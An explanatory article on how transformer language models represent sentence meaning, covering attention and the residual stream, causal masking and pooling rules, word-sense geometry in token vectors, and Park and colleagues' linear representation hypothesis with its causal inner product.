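# How transformers represent the meaning of whole sentences

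## How a transformer represents a sentence

A transformer is a type of neural network that converts text into vectors (long lists of numbers) and computes with them. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. The network reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and keeps a separate vector for each token at every stage. It has no vector for the sentence as a whole, but language models can translate sentences, reword them and answer questions about them, so the information they use about a sentence's meaning must be somewhere in the token vectors. Researchers only partly understand where it is and what form it takes. *Semantic Geometry of Sentence Embeddings* (Tehenan, 2025) noted that researchers had found a clear geometric organisation in the vectors of single words but not yet in those of sentences.

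### From tokens to a prediction

Suppose each word in "The doctor helped the lawyer" is one token. The model first looks up each token in a table that has one vector of learned numbers per vocabulary entry, so "doctor" starts with the same vector in any text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what happens inside a layer. It begins with attention, the only step in which information moves from one token to another. From each hidden state the model computes a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. To update position $i$, it compares the query at $i$ with the key at each available position $j$ and turns the results into weights:

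$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. If the position of "lawyer" puts most of its weight on "helped" and "doctor", its update comes mostly from those two words. Each layer runs many such operations in parallel, and training alone determines what information each one gathers.

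After attention comes a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each position on its own. The model adds both outputs to the vector that was already there:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}_i^{l} + \text{FFN}_i^{l}$$

A hidden state is the running sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added at that position. Researchers call this sum the residual stream.

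At the top of the stack, the model converts the final vector at the last position into a prediction. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write this step as

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_n^{L})\right)$$

where $L$ is the last layer, $n$ the last position, and LN a rescaling step. The matrix $W_U$ has one row per vocabulary entry. Multiplying the vector by it gives each possible next token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

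DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek (2026), has 61 layers that each take in 7,168 numbers per token. In a plain transformer of that size, a five-word sentence with one token per word would have 305 hidden states, containing about 2.2 million numbers in total.

Some recent models no longer use the plain sum. DeepSeek-V4 widens the residual stream to four parallel vectors per token, with learned weights for mixing them, reading from them and writing to them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 keeps a single path, but learned weights set how strongly its layers draw on the outputs of earlier layers. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that a standard transformer adds these outputs with equal weight. In models like these two, "the hidden state at layer 20" needs a more careful definition. The older DeepSeek-V3 uses the plain sum, and Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025)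 made their main measurements of text on it in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*.

### Which positions can reflect the whole sentence

Most current language models are decoders, which produce text from left to right. During training, a mask keeps the model from using later words, since it could otherwise copy the next word instead of predicting it. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the mask sets the attention scores of all later positions to $-\infty$, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

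In the example, the vector at "doctor" can depend only on "The doctor", and the vector at "helped" can depend only on the first three words. If someone replaces "lawyer" with "thief", the hidden states of the first four tokens stay exactly the same in every layer. Only the vectors at the last word and at any later token, such as a full stop or an end-of-text marker, can reflect the whole sentence.

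*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) shows that averaging token vectors can overstate how similar two sentences are when each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings" have identical vectors for their first three words, which makes their averages more alike. The paper's remedy is to feed in the sentence twice and use the vectors from the second copy, where every token can attend to the whole first copy.

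Encoders don't have this restriction, so every position, even that of the opening "The", can draw on all five words. BERT, an encoder Google released in 2018, learned by filling in hidden words in the middle of a text. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) notes that models like BERT commonly have no mask.

The mask only limits what a vector could contain. Training shapes a decoder's last vector to predict the next token, which after "The doctor helped the lawyer" might be a full stop or the word "with". That vector doesn't need to hold the whole sentence either, because attention at later positions can read the hidden states of "doctor" and "helped" directly. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues treat meaning as a global property of all the tokens, which attention may concentrate to some extent in a single position. Experiments are needed to measure how much it does so.

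### Token vectors, concept directions and sentence representations

Researchers use the word "representation" for three different things, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

A token vector is the hidden state of one token at one layer, such as "doctor" at layer 20. Researchers can find which other words have vectors near it, or measure how far it moves when the surrounding text changes.

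A concept direction does not belong to any particular text. It is a direction in vector space along which one attribute changes, such as gender or language. Lombardo and colleagues credit Park and colleagues with the formal version of the idea that models encode high-level features in this way. A common recipe for finding a direction, which Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, used for concepts such as hedging and academic tone, is to subtract one average from another:

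$$v_c = \bar{\phi}(X^{+}) - \bar{\phi}(X^{-})$$

Here $\phi$ gives one vector per passage, $X^{+}$ is a set of passages that show the concept, and $X^{-}$ is a set of passages that don't. Agarwal used 700 passages in each set.

A representation of a whole sentence has to capture who did what to whom, often in a combination that never occurred in the training data. The vector for "doctor" and a direction for professions are not enough to determine whether the doctor gave or received help. The representation may be the full set of hidden states or a sentence vector, which is a single vector that stands for the whole sentence.

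Agarwal's method averages over the tokens of a passage, which gives a single vector for that passage. It also averages over hundreds of passages, which removes most of what is particular to any one of them. An average over tokens is easy to mistake for a token vector, because it has as many dimensions as a single hidden state and comes from the same layer. Findings about such averages are about whole sequences.

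### Pooling rules

Pooling is the rule that turns many token vectors into one sentence vector. For a sentence with hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ at some chosen layer, the usual rules are:

- *Last token:* take $h_n$ and discard the rest.
- *Mean:* take the average, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i$.
- *Concatenation:* join the last $N$ hidden states end to end, giving a vector $N$ times as long.
- *Special token:* add a token that is not a word of the sentence, and take its hidden state.
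- *Max:* for each coordinate, take the highest value that any token reaches.

Which of these methods make sense depends on the architecture. According to *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), the last token is the most common choice for decoders, since it alone has the full context. BERT's special token comes first, which is harmless in an encoder. In a decoder, the first token's vector depends on nothing that follows, and using it was among the weakest of the 19 rules Agarwal compared on three decoders. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), an early system for producing sentence vectors from BERT, tried the special token, the mean and the maximum, and made the mean its default.

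A claim about a sentence's vector should specify both the layer and the pooling rule, because every pooling rule loses information or adds a constraint. Taking the mean weights all tokens equally, so it dilutes a signal that only a few of them hold. Max pooling keeps that signal but is more sensitive to outliers, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes. Concatenation preserves token order but requires every sentence to contribute the same number of tokens. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) had to use the last six tokens in one dataset and the last three in another, because the shortest sentences in each had no more.

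### What a representation of sentence meaning should do

A good representation of meaning should place sentences together when they mean the same thing and apart when they don't, regardless of how similar they look. Comparing "The doctor helped the lawyer" with three other sentences tests both requirements.

| Sentence | Relation to "The doctor helped the lawyer" | Expected position |
|---|---|---|
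| "The lawyer was helped by the doctor" | Paraphrase in the passive | Close |
| "Il medico ha aiutato l'avvocato" | Italian translation, no words in common | Close |
| "The lawyer helped the doctor" | Same five words, roles exchanged | Further away |

The passive and the Italian sentence should also be close to each other, and the reversed sentence should be further from all three. "Close" is relative here, and its exact meaning depends on the similarity measure. For translations, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues describe an ideal case in which a perfect network, given the two versions separately, would produce equivalent representations of them somewhere in its layers. Tehenan adds entailment as another form of similarity. Distance captures entailment less well, because the ordinary distance between two points is the same in both directions, while entailment can hold in only one. For example,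 the first sentence implies "The doctor helped someone" but is not implied by it.

These expectations rest on the principle of compositionality, which holds that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and on how syntax combines them. The reversed sentence has the same parts, combined differently.

Adding up word vectors fails this test because, as *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (Grindrod, 2026) explains, a sum contains nothing about how the words relate to each other. "The doctor helped the lawyer" and "The lawyer helped the doctor" start from the same five vectors, so their sums are identical. Adding a vector for each position does not help, because both sentences fill the same five positions. The passive paraphrase, with its extra "was" and "by", ends up farther from the original than the sentence with the opposite meaning does.

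Attention gives "doctor" in second place a different hidden state from "doctor" in fifth place, so the means of the two sentences can differ. They may still be very close, because the sentences have so much in common. Last-token pooling has a different problem, since the passive paraphrase and the reversed sentence both end in "doctor" while the original ends in "lawyer".

If a model's vectors passed all these tests, we would know that they carry information about meaning, but not that the model uses it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to it, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about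 both the city's streets and the ink available at the printing works, but someone navigating by the map uses only the information about the streets.

Agarwal's benchmark compared pooling rules for detecting a concept. Agarwal also took the directions produced by the best-performing rules and added them to a model's hidden states to make it express the concept more, but this had almost no effect.

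### A sentence whose meaning depends on its use

Some sentences raise a problem that no choice of layer or pooling rule removes. Grindrod discusses an example from the philosopher Charles Travis, "The leaves are green", said of a plant whose brown leaves have been painted green. The sentence is true when said to a decorator who wants something green for the hall, but arguably false when said to a botanist trying to identify the plant. The words and syntax are the same in both cases, so they do not account for the difference.

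Philosophers disagree about what the sentence itself means in such a case. Contextualists hold that what any sentence expresses can vary with the occasion. Semantic minimalists grant that speakers convey different things but maintain that the sentence has its own literal content, which some identify with what all its uses have in common. A contextualist would want the decorator's sentence to be represented differently from the botanist's, while a minimalist could accept the same representation for both.

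Grindrod argues that transformers combine elements of both views, because each word begins with a fixed vector and attention then modifies it without any built-in restriction. If a paragraph about the botanist comes before the sentence, a decoder's hidden states for "green" will differ from those it computes for the sentence alone. The decoder can't make that adjustment if the paragraph comes afterwards, or if the relevant facts aren't in its input. An experiment that uses "The leaves are green" by itself produces the same hidden states for both uses of the sentence, so it can only measure what the two uses share.

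## What the geometry of individual tokens shows

A transformer looks up the same vector for "bank" whether the sentence is about a river or a loan, and each layer then adjusts that vector to the context. Researchers can measure how easily the original word can still be identified from the adjusted vector.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states, to identify the token each hidden state belongs to. This was easy in the earliest layers, hardest around the middle of the network, somewhat easier in later layers, and harder again near the end. When a probe fails, it shows only that a linear map can't recover the token's identity, which may still be there in the hidden state. Still, the result rules out a steady progression from word to meaning.

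### Early measurements of context

In 2019, researchers had just begun to replace fixed word vectors with vectors that depend on context. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much context affects the vectors in BERT, the decoder GPT-2 and ELMo, an older system that is not a transformer. It used sentences that have words in common. For example, "dog" appears in one sentence about a dog running along a road and in another about a dog with bacon on its back.

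The main measure, self-similarity, compares a word's vectors across the $n$ sentences that contain it:

$$\text{self-similarity}_\ell(w) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j<k}\cos\left(h_j^{\ell}, h_k^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $h_j^{\ell}$ is the word's vector in sentence $j$ at layer $\ell$, and the cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A self-similarity of 1 means that context has no effect on the word's vector. Unrelated words can also have similar vectors (anisotropy), so Ethayarajh subtracted the average cosine between randomly chosen words. After this correction, self-similarity fell towards the upper layers in all three models and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer.

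Intra-sentence similarity is the average cosine between each word's vector and the mean of all the word vectors in its sentence. If context gave every word a copy of the sentence's overall meaning, this similarity should rise with depth. It did in ELMo. In BERT, the vectors of words in the same sentence mostly became less similar in the upper layers, though they stayed more similar than those of random words. In GPT-2, they were no more similar than those of random words, even though GPT-2's vectors depended on context the most.

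Ethayarajh also found that one fixed vector could account for, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors. The vectors for words like "the", "of" and "to" were among those that varied most, although these words have few senses, which suggests that the variety of contexts matters more than the number of meanings. Ethayarajh concluded that the models don't simply pick from a short list of senses for each word. A word's vectors could still form clusters, as long as the vectors within each cluster vary a lot.

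In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) found that a word's vectors can cluster by meaning. They retrieved 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a chosen word, took the word's vector from each and projected the vectors onto a plane. The vectors for "die" formed separate clusters for three meanings, and position within one cluster varied with how many people died.

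To check this numerically, they averaged the vectors for each sense in a labelled corpus, then gave each new occurrence of a word the sense whose average was nearest. This method scored 71.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure of accuracy, against 64.8 for always guessing the word's most common sense. They also trained a linear map that cut the vectors from 768 numbers to 128, and the method still scored 71.2. They took this as a sign that word sense occupies a smaller subspace. But a random map of the same size scored 69.6, so the evidence for a special subspace is modest.

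In their last experiment, they took 25,096 pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". The share of the word's final-layer vectors that were closer to the average for the wrong sense rose from 2.43% in the separate sentences to 8.23% in the joined ones. Adding a random sentence instead did not have this effect. The vector for "went" had picked up some of the meaning of the other "went", which is irrelevant to its own clause.

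### Ambiguous words in decoders

A decoder can use only the words before an ambiguous word to interpret it. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, therefore chose sentences where the clue comes first, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They tested Pythia, a family of open decoders, on 504 sentence pairs and compared the distance between the ambiguous word's two vectors with people's ratings of how related the meanings were. Distance explained 15% of the variation in the ratings in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and 60% in a model with 6.9 billion, close to the human benchmark of 64%.

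They also looked for the attention heads (the parallel attention operations within a layer) that carry information from the clue to the noun. In the smallest model, one head put an average of 76% of its attention on the clue. When they inserted "sort of" before "lamb", this head mostly attended to "of", so it seems mainly to attend to the previous word. Another head in the same layer still attended to the clue. Disabling these two heads made the smallest model's vectors match human ratings less well. In a model with 410 million parameters, disabling the heads that attended to the clue most reliably had a very small effect on average and none in the best layer, perhaps because other heads perform the same function.

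The layer at which the senses are furthest apart is less settled. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) found that the lower layers of Llama 2 encode word meaning more strongly than the higher layers. Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, found that the best layer for separating senses depends on the model family.

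In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared a word's vectors with the predictions made from them. They tested three decoders, each on about 160 pairs of sentences containing words like "bank" and about 90 pairs containing words that have gained a new meaning, like "mouse". At each layer, they measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the word's vectors in the two sentences. They also applied the model's final prediction step to each vector, as if that layer were the last, and measured how much the two predictions differed.

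| Pairs compared | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words, GPT-2 Small (mean) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Ambiguous words, Qwen2.5-32B (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Ambiguous words, Llama-3.2-3B (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Same word in reordered sentences, Llama-3.2-3B (median) | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

In all three models, the vectors moved apart and then partly back together, while the predictions kept diverging and differed most in the late layers. This is possible because the prediction step responds more strongly to some directions than to others, so a small difference between two vectors can have a large effect on the predictions.

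Scott and colleagues then replaced the word's vector in one sentence with its vector from the other, a method known as activation patching. They checked how many of the ten most likely next tokens now matched the other sentence's. For words like "bank", the overlap was 23–34% after swaps in early layers, 66–79% in middle layers and 95–97% in late ones. The overlap in late layers is bound to be high, because a prediction depends only on the final vector at its own position. The middle-layer result is more informative, because much of the network still has to process the swapped vector.

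The table's last row controls for word order by comparing the vectors for "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", which swaps agent and patient. These distances were smaller than those for ambiguous words in every layer, so a change of position or role alone can't explain the main result. But the reordered sentences contain the same words, while most words differ between the sentences about banks. Isolating the effect of word sense would also require comparing an unambiguous word in two unrelated sentences.

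The test sentences have a more serious problem, because the clue often comes after the ambiguous word. In "The bank of the river was muddy", a decoder computes the vector at "bank" from "The bank" alone. The test set for all three models also included "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", whose vectors at "pen" must be identical in every layer of a decoder. The distances in the table therefore partly reflect differences in earlier wording that are unrelated to the word's sense.

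### Why next-token training groups related words

Next-token training never labels a word as an animal or a verb, yet related words end up with similar vectors. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, trace this to which words can follow which contexts. They describe the training data as a matrix $S$ with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context and 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting each column's average gives $\tilde{S}$, which a standard method called singular value decomposition splits into patterns ranked by strength:

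$$\tilde{S} = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

Each column of $U$ gives each word's score on one pattern, the matching column of $V$ gives each context's score, and $\Sigma$ holds the patterns' strengths. Under the theory's assumptions, long training brings the word vectors close in direction to the rows of $U\Sigma^{1/2}$, and the context vectors (the final vectors from which the model predicts the next word) close in direction to the rows of $V\Sigma^{1/2}$, up to a shared rotation.

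A small version of their own example has four words that can complete "The organism that … is":

| | moves | uses sunlight for food | stays warm-blooded |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| trout | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tulip | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| apple | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The strongest pattern gives "dog" 0.63, "trout" 0.36 and both plants −0.49, so it separates animals from plants. The next one gives "dog" 0.60, "trout" −0.79 and both plants 0.10, so it mainly separates the two animals.

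The theory also predicts that models learn strong patterns first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis proved this for a simpler loss function than the usual one, and saw the same order when they trained a two-layer transformer. The model distinguished animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data, but learned finer distinctions such as "lives in water" only between the 40th and the 200th.

The theory assumes that vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, which is rarely true of real models. It also assumes that context vectors can take any value, so it doesn't cover what attention can or can't compute. In data from real text, single patterns often had no clear interpretation, but combinations of five to seven gave recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs and months.

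According to the theory, two contexts that allow exactly the same next words get the same vector, even if their meanings differ, because their columns in $\tilde{S}$ are identical. For example, nearly the same words can follow "The doctor helped the lawyer" and "The lawyer helped the doctor". Learning to predict the next word therefore does little to separate the vectors for these two sentences at the last position, although learning to predict later text may separate them.

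### One word in two sentences

Scott and colleagues used "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money" in their patching experiment. "Bank" is the third word in both sentences, so its vector is the same in both before the first layer. In that layer, attention at "bank" can draw on "The" and "steep" in one sentence and on "The" and "local" in the other, and the two vectors diverge.

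Someone with only these two vectors could probably tell that one bank is land and the other a business, and might recover some information about the adjectives. In a decoder, the vectors contain nothing about what either bank holds. For other pairs, the difference between vectors can correspond only loosely to the difference in meaning.

| Pair of sentences | Sense of "bank" | Vectors at "bank" in a decoder |
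|---|---|---|
| "The steep bank holds the water" / "The local bank holds my money" | Different | Different |
| "The bank of the river was muddy" / "The bank of England raised rates" | Different | Identical |
| "The steep bank holds the water" / "The steep bank collapsed overnight" | Same | Identical |
| "The bank sued the customer" / "The customer sued the bank" | Same | Different |

Larger models are nevertheless good at identifying the meaning of "bank". *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) gave models a list of possible senses, and the larger Llama 3 model got 97.8% of the "bank" examples right, while the smaller Mistral model got 60.9%. When the clue comes after the word, a decoder has to use vectors at later positions to identify the sense.

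An encoder could give "bank" a different vector in all four pairs, since every position has access to the whole sentence. But a test of word sense would not detect whether the vector reflects who sued whom, because "bank" means a business in both lawsuits.

### From contextual tokens to sentence meaning

Every token vector depends on context, but this shows that the vectors represent the meaning of the sentence only if several further premises hold.

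In an encoder, each token's context is the whole sentence, but in a decoder this is true only from the last word onwards.

The sense clusters and the match with human ratings show that when context changes a word's vector, some of the change reflects meaning. But the vector for "the" varies as much as almost any word's, even though its meaning stays the same, and the vector for "went" shifted towards a sense that belonged to another clause.

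The argument also assumes that the vectors jointly contain everything the sentence's meaning depends on. This is trivially true in one sense, because the starting vectors and their order already determine the text, as a list of the words would. The stronger claim is that the layers transform this information so that relations such as who chased whom can be read from the vectors. Studies of word sense don't test this claim, and neither does the control with the cat and the mouse. In "The cat chased the mouse", a decoder's vector for "cat" can't record that the cat did the chasing, because the decoder computes that vector before it reaches "chased".

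Finally, the model has to use the information. Patching shows that an ambiguous word's vector affects the next-token prediction. A comparable test for sentence meaning would swap vectors between "The doctor helped the lawyer" and "The lawyer helped the doctor", then check whether the model changes its answer about who received help.

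## Concepts as directions in the work of Park and colleagues

Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives roughly the same result as subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen". Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found this in 2013 for an early kind of word vector, and researchers have since looked for similar regularities in language models. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent high-level concepts, such as gender, tense or language, as directions in their vector space.

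Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that researchers had used the hypothesis in at least three senses:

- *Subspace:* the differences between "woman" and "man", "queen" and "king" and all similar pairs lie along one line.
- *Measurement:* a linear probe can read the concept's value from a vector.
- *Intervention:* adding a certain vector changes the concept in the model's output and leaves other concepts alone.

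A direction that works in one sense need not work in the others. Park and colleagues gave definitions under which all three senses agree.

### Two representations of one concept

They write the model's last step, the prediction of the next token $y$ after a context $x$, as

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y'))}$$

In a standard transformer, the context vector $\lambda(x)$ is the final vector at the last position, after rescaling, and the output vector $\gamma(y)$ is the row for token $y$ in the matrix $W_U$.

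For Park and colleagues, a concept is something about the output that can change while everything else stays the same. They define each concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. The pairs for the male-to-female concept include "king" and "queen", and "actor" and "actress".

Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely. Gender and the change from English to French are separable, because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both.

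A concept $W$ has a representation in the output space if the difference between the two words points the same way for every pair:

$$\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}) = \alpha\,\bar\gamma_W, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

The length $\alpha$ may vary from pair to pair, but the direction $\bar\gamma_W$ may not. This direction also works as a probe. Suppose the next word is either "king" or "queen". The sum in the denominator is the same for both, so it cancels from the odds:

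$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\,\lambda(x)^\top\bar\gamma_W$$

An ordinary probe can pick up accidental correlations. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained to detect French might partly detect maleness. The direction $\bar\gamma_W$ avoids this because it comes from pairs that differ in only one concept.

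The representation in the input space comes from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second context must make a female next word more likely without changing the probabilities of any separable concept. If the differences between the context vectors of all such pairs point the same way, that shared direction $\bar\lambda_W$ represents the concept. It satisfies

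$$\bar\lambda_W^\top\bar\gamma_W > 0, \qquad \bar\lambda_W^\top\bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

for every separable concept $Z$. Adding $\bar\lambda_W$ to a context vector therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" but leaves the odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged.

### Why ordinary angles are arbitrary

Researchers often compare two concept directions by the cosine of the angle between them. Park and colleagues showed that training gives no reason to trust this angle. Take any invertible matrix $A$ and any fixed vector $\beta$, and replace the model's vectors as follows:

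$$g(y) = A\gamma(y) + \beta, \qquad \ell(x) = A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$$

The new score of each token is

$$\ell(x)^\top g(y) = \lambda(x)^\top A^{-1}\big(A\gamma(y) + \beta\big) = \lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y) + \lambda(x)^\top A^{-1}\beta$$

The last term is the same for every token, so softmax removes it and the probabilities stay the same. Training depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it can't favour the old vectors over the new ones, even though the angles between vectors change.

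A four-word vocabulary with two-dimensional vectors is enough to show this. Let $A = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ and $\beta = 0$, and suppose a context's vector is $(2, 1)$ before the change and $(2, -1)$ after it.

| Word | Vector before | Vector after | Score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| roi | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
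| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 |

Before the change, the gender direction is (1, 0) and the direction from English to French is (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. Afterwards, the directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their cosine is 0.71. Someone who measured only the second version might conclude that the model links French with femininity, although the two versions make identical predictions.

The existence of a direction is more robust than its angle to other directions. In the example, the differences within the two gender pairs are still equal after the change. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them.

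### The causal inner product

Angles depend on an inner product, a rule that takes two vectors and returns a number. The vectors are perpendicular when that number is zero. The ordinary dot product is one example. Park and colleagues proposed using an inner product under which causally separable concepts are always perpendicular, and called it a causal inner product.

Finding one directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. They used an assumption about vocabulary instead. If someone picks a word at random from the model's vocabulary and learns that it is French, this says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption leads to a family of possible rules, of which they chose the simplest:

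$$\langle\bar\gamma_W, \bar\gamma_Z\rangle_C = \bar\gamma_W^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_Z$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which measures how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. Park and colleagues had no principle for preferring this member of the family, but the assumption excludes most other rules.

This formula also solves the problem in the four-word example. When $A$ changes the vectors, it also changes their covariance, and the two effects cancel. The covariance matrix is $\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ before the change and $\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ after it. The product of the gender and language directions, computed with the inverse of the corresponding covariance matrix, is zero in both cases.

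The causal inner product also links the two representations of a concept. With the formula above, multiplying the output direction by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ gives the input direction, so researchers can turn a probe into a vector for changing the model's output. This is useful because pairs of contexts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find. Whitening changes the coordinates to $g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\gamma(y)$ and $\ell(x) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{1/2}\lambda(x)$. In these coordinates, the two directions are the same and the ordinary dot product equals the causal inner product.

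### Tests on 27 concepts

Park and colleagues tested these ideas on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. They used 22 concepts from a standard collection of word analogies, four changes of language, and one contrast between common words and rarer synonyms. More than half of the 27 concepts concern word forms, such as plurals, past tenses and capital letters. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs. Every word had to be a single token, so they could not use "princess", which LLaMA-2 splits into two.

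For each pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked how well the left-out pair lined up with it. For 26 of the concepts, the left-out pairs lined up much better than random pairs of words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

Most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, while related ones, such as the verb forms, were not. Park and colleagues were surprised that most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were also perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, though the causal inner product was clearly better. On Gemma-2B, a Google model, only the causal inner product worked.

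Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for why concepts appear as directions and why ordinary angles partly work. In their simplified model of language, a context fixes some yes-or-no concepts, the others follow with certain probabilities, and together they determine the next word. They proved that training by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps, can make the differences for a concept parallel and independent concepts almost perpendicular under the ordinary dot product. The proof about parallel differences covers a simplified part of training in which the context vectors stay fixed.

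Park and colleagues ran two further tests on real contexts. In the first, the direction from French to Spanish separated passages of French Wikipedia from passages of Spanish Wikipedia, and the gender direction did not. In the second, they added the gender direction, at increasing strength, to the context vector of "Long live the". The most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", and "king" eventually fell out of the top five. When they did the same with "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely next word became "woman", with "queen" second. Across 15 such prompts, adding the gender direction raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but not the odds of the capitalised "King" over "king".

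### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts have no opposite. For example, English has no word that differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) therefore extended the theory to binary features such as "is an animal".

They required that adding the animal vector make animal words more likely without favouring any kind of animal. Adding a vector $\ell$ changes the log odds of "dog" over "robin" by $\ell^\top(g(\text{dog}) - g(\text{robin}))$. For the animal vector this change must be zero, so every animal word must have the same dot product with it. By the same argument, all other words must share a single value, and a suitable choice of origin makes that value zero. A feature $w$ then has a vector $\ell_w$ with a definite length as well as a direction:

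$$\ell_w^\top g(y) = \begin{cases}\lVert\ell_w\rVert^2 & \text{if } y \text{ has the feature}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In an invented example that meets these conditions exactly, the vector for "animal" is (2, 0, 0), the vector for "mammal" is (2, 1, 0) and the vector for "bird" is (2, 0, 1). The last three columns give how much adding a vector to the context changes each word's score.

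| Word | Output vector | Add animal | Add mammal | Add bird minus mammal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1, −4) | +4 | +5 | −5 |
| robin | (2, −4, 1) | +4 | 0 | +5 |
| trout | (2, −4, −4) | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| sandwich | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding "animal" raises all three animals equally. Adding the difference between "bird" and "mammal", which is (0, −1, 1), raises robins relative to dogs and has no effect on trout or sandwiches.

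The animal vector is perpendicular to this difference and to the step from "animal" to "mammal", which is (0, 1, 0). Park and colleagues proved that, whenever the feature vectors exist, a parent's vector is perpendicular to the differences between its children's vectors and to the step from itself to any child. The children's vectors are not perpendicular to each other, because they all contain the parent's vector. In the example, the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" have a cosine of 0.8.

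A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, becomes a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners are the vectors of the four features. If the model can set the four probabilities freely, the shape is a tetrahedron.

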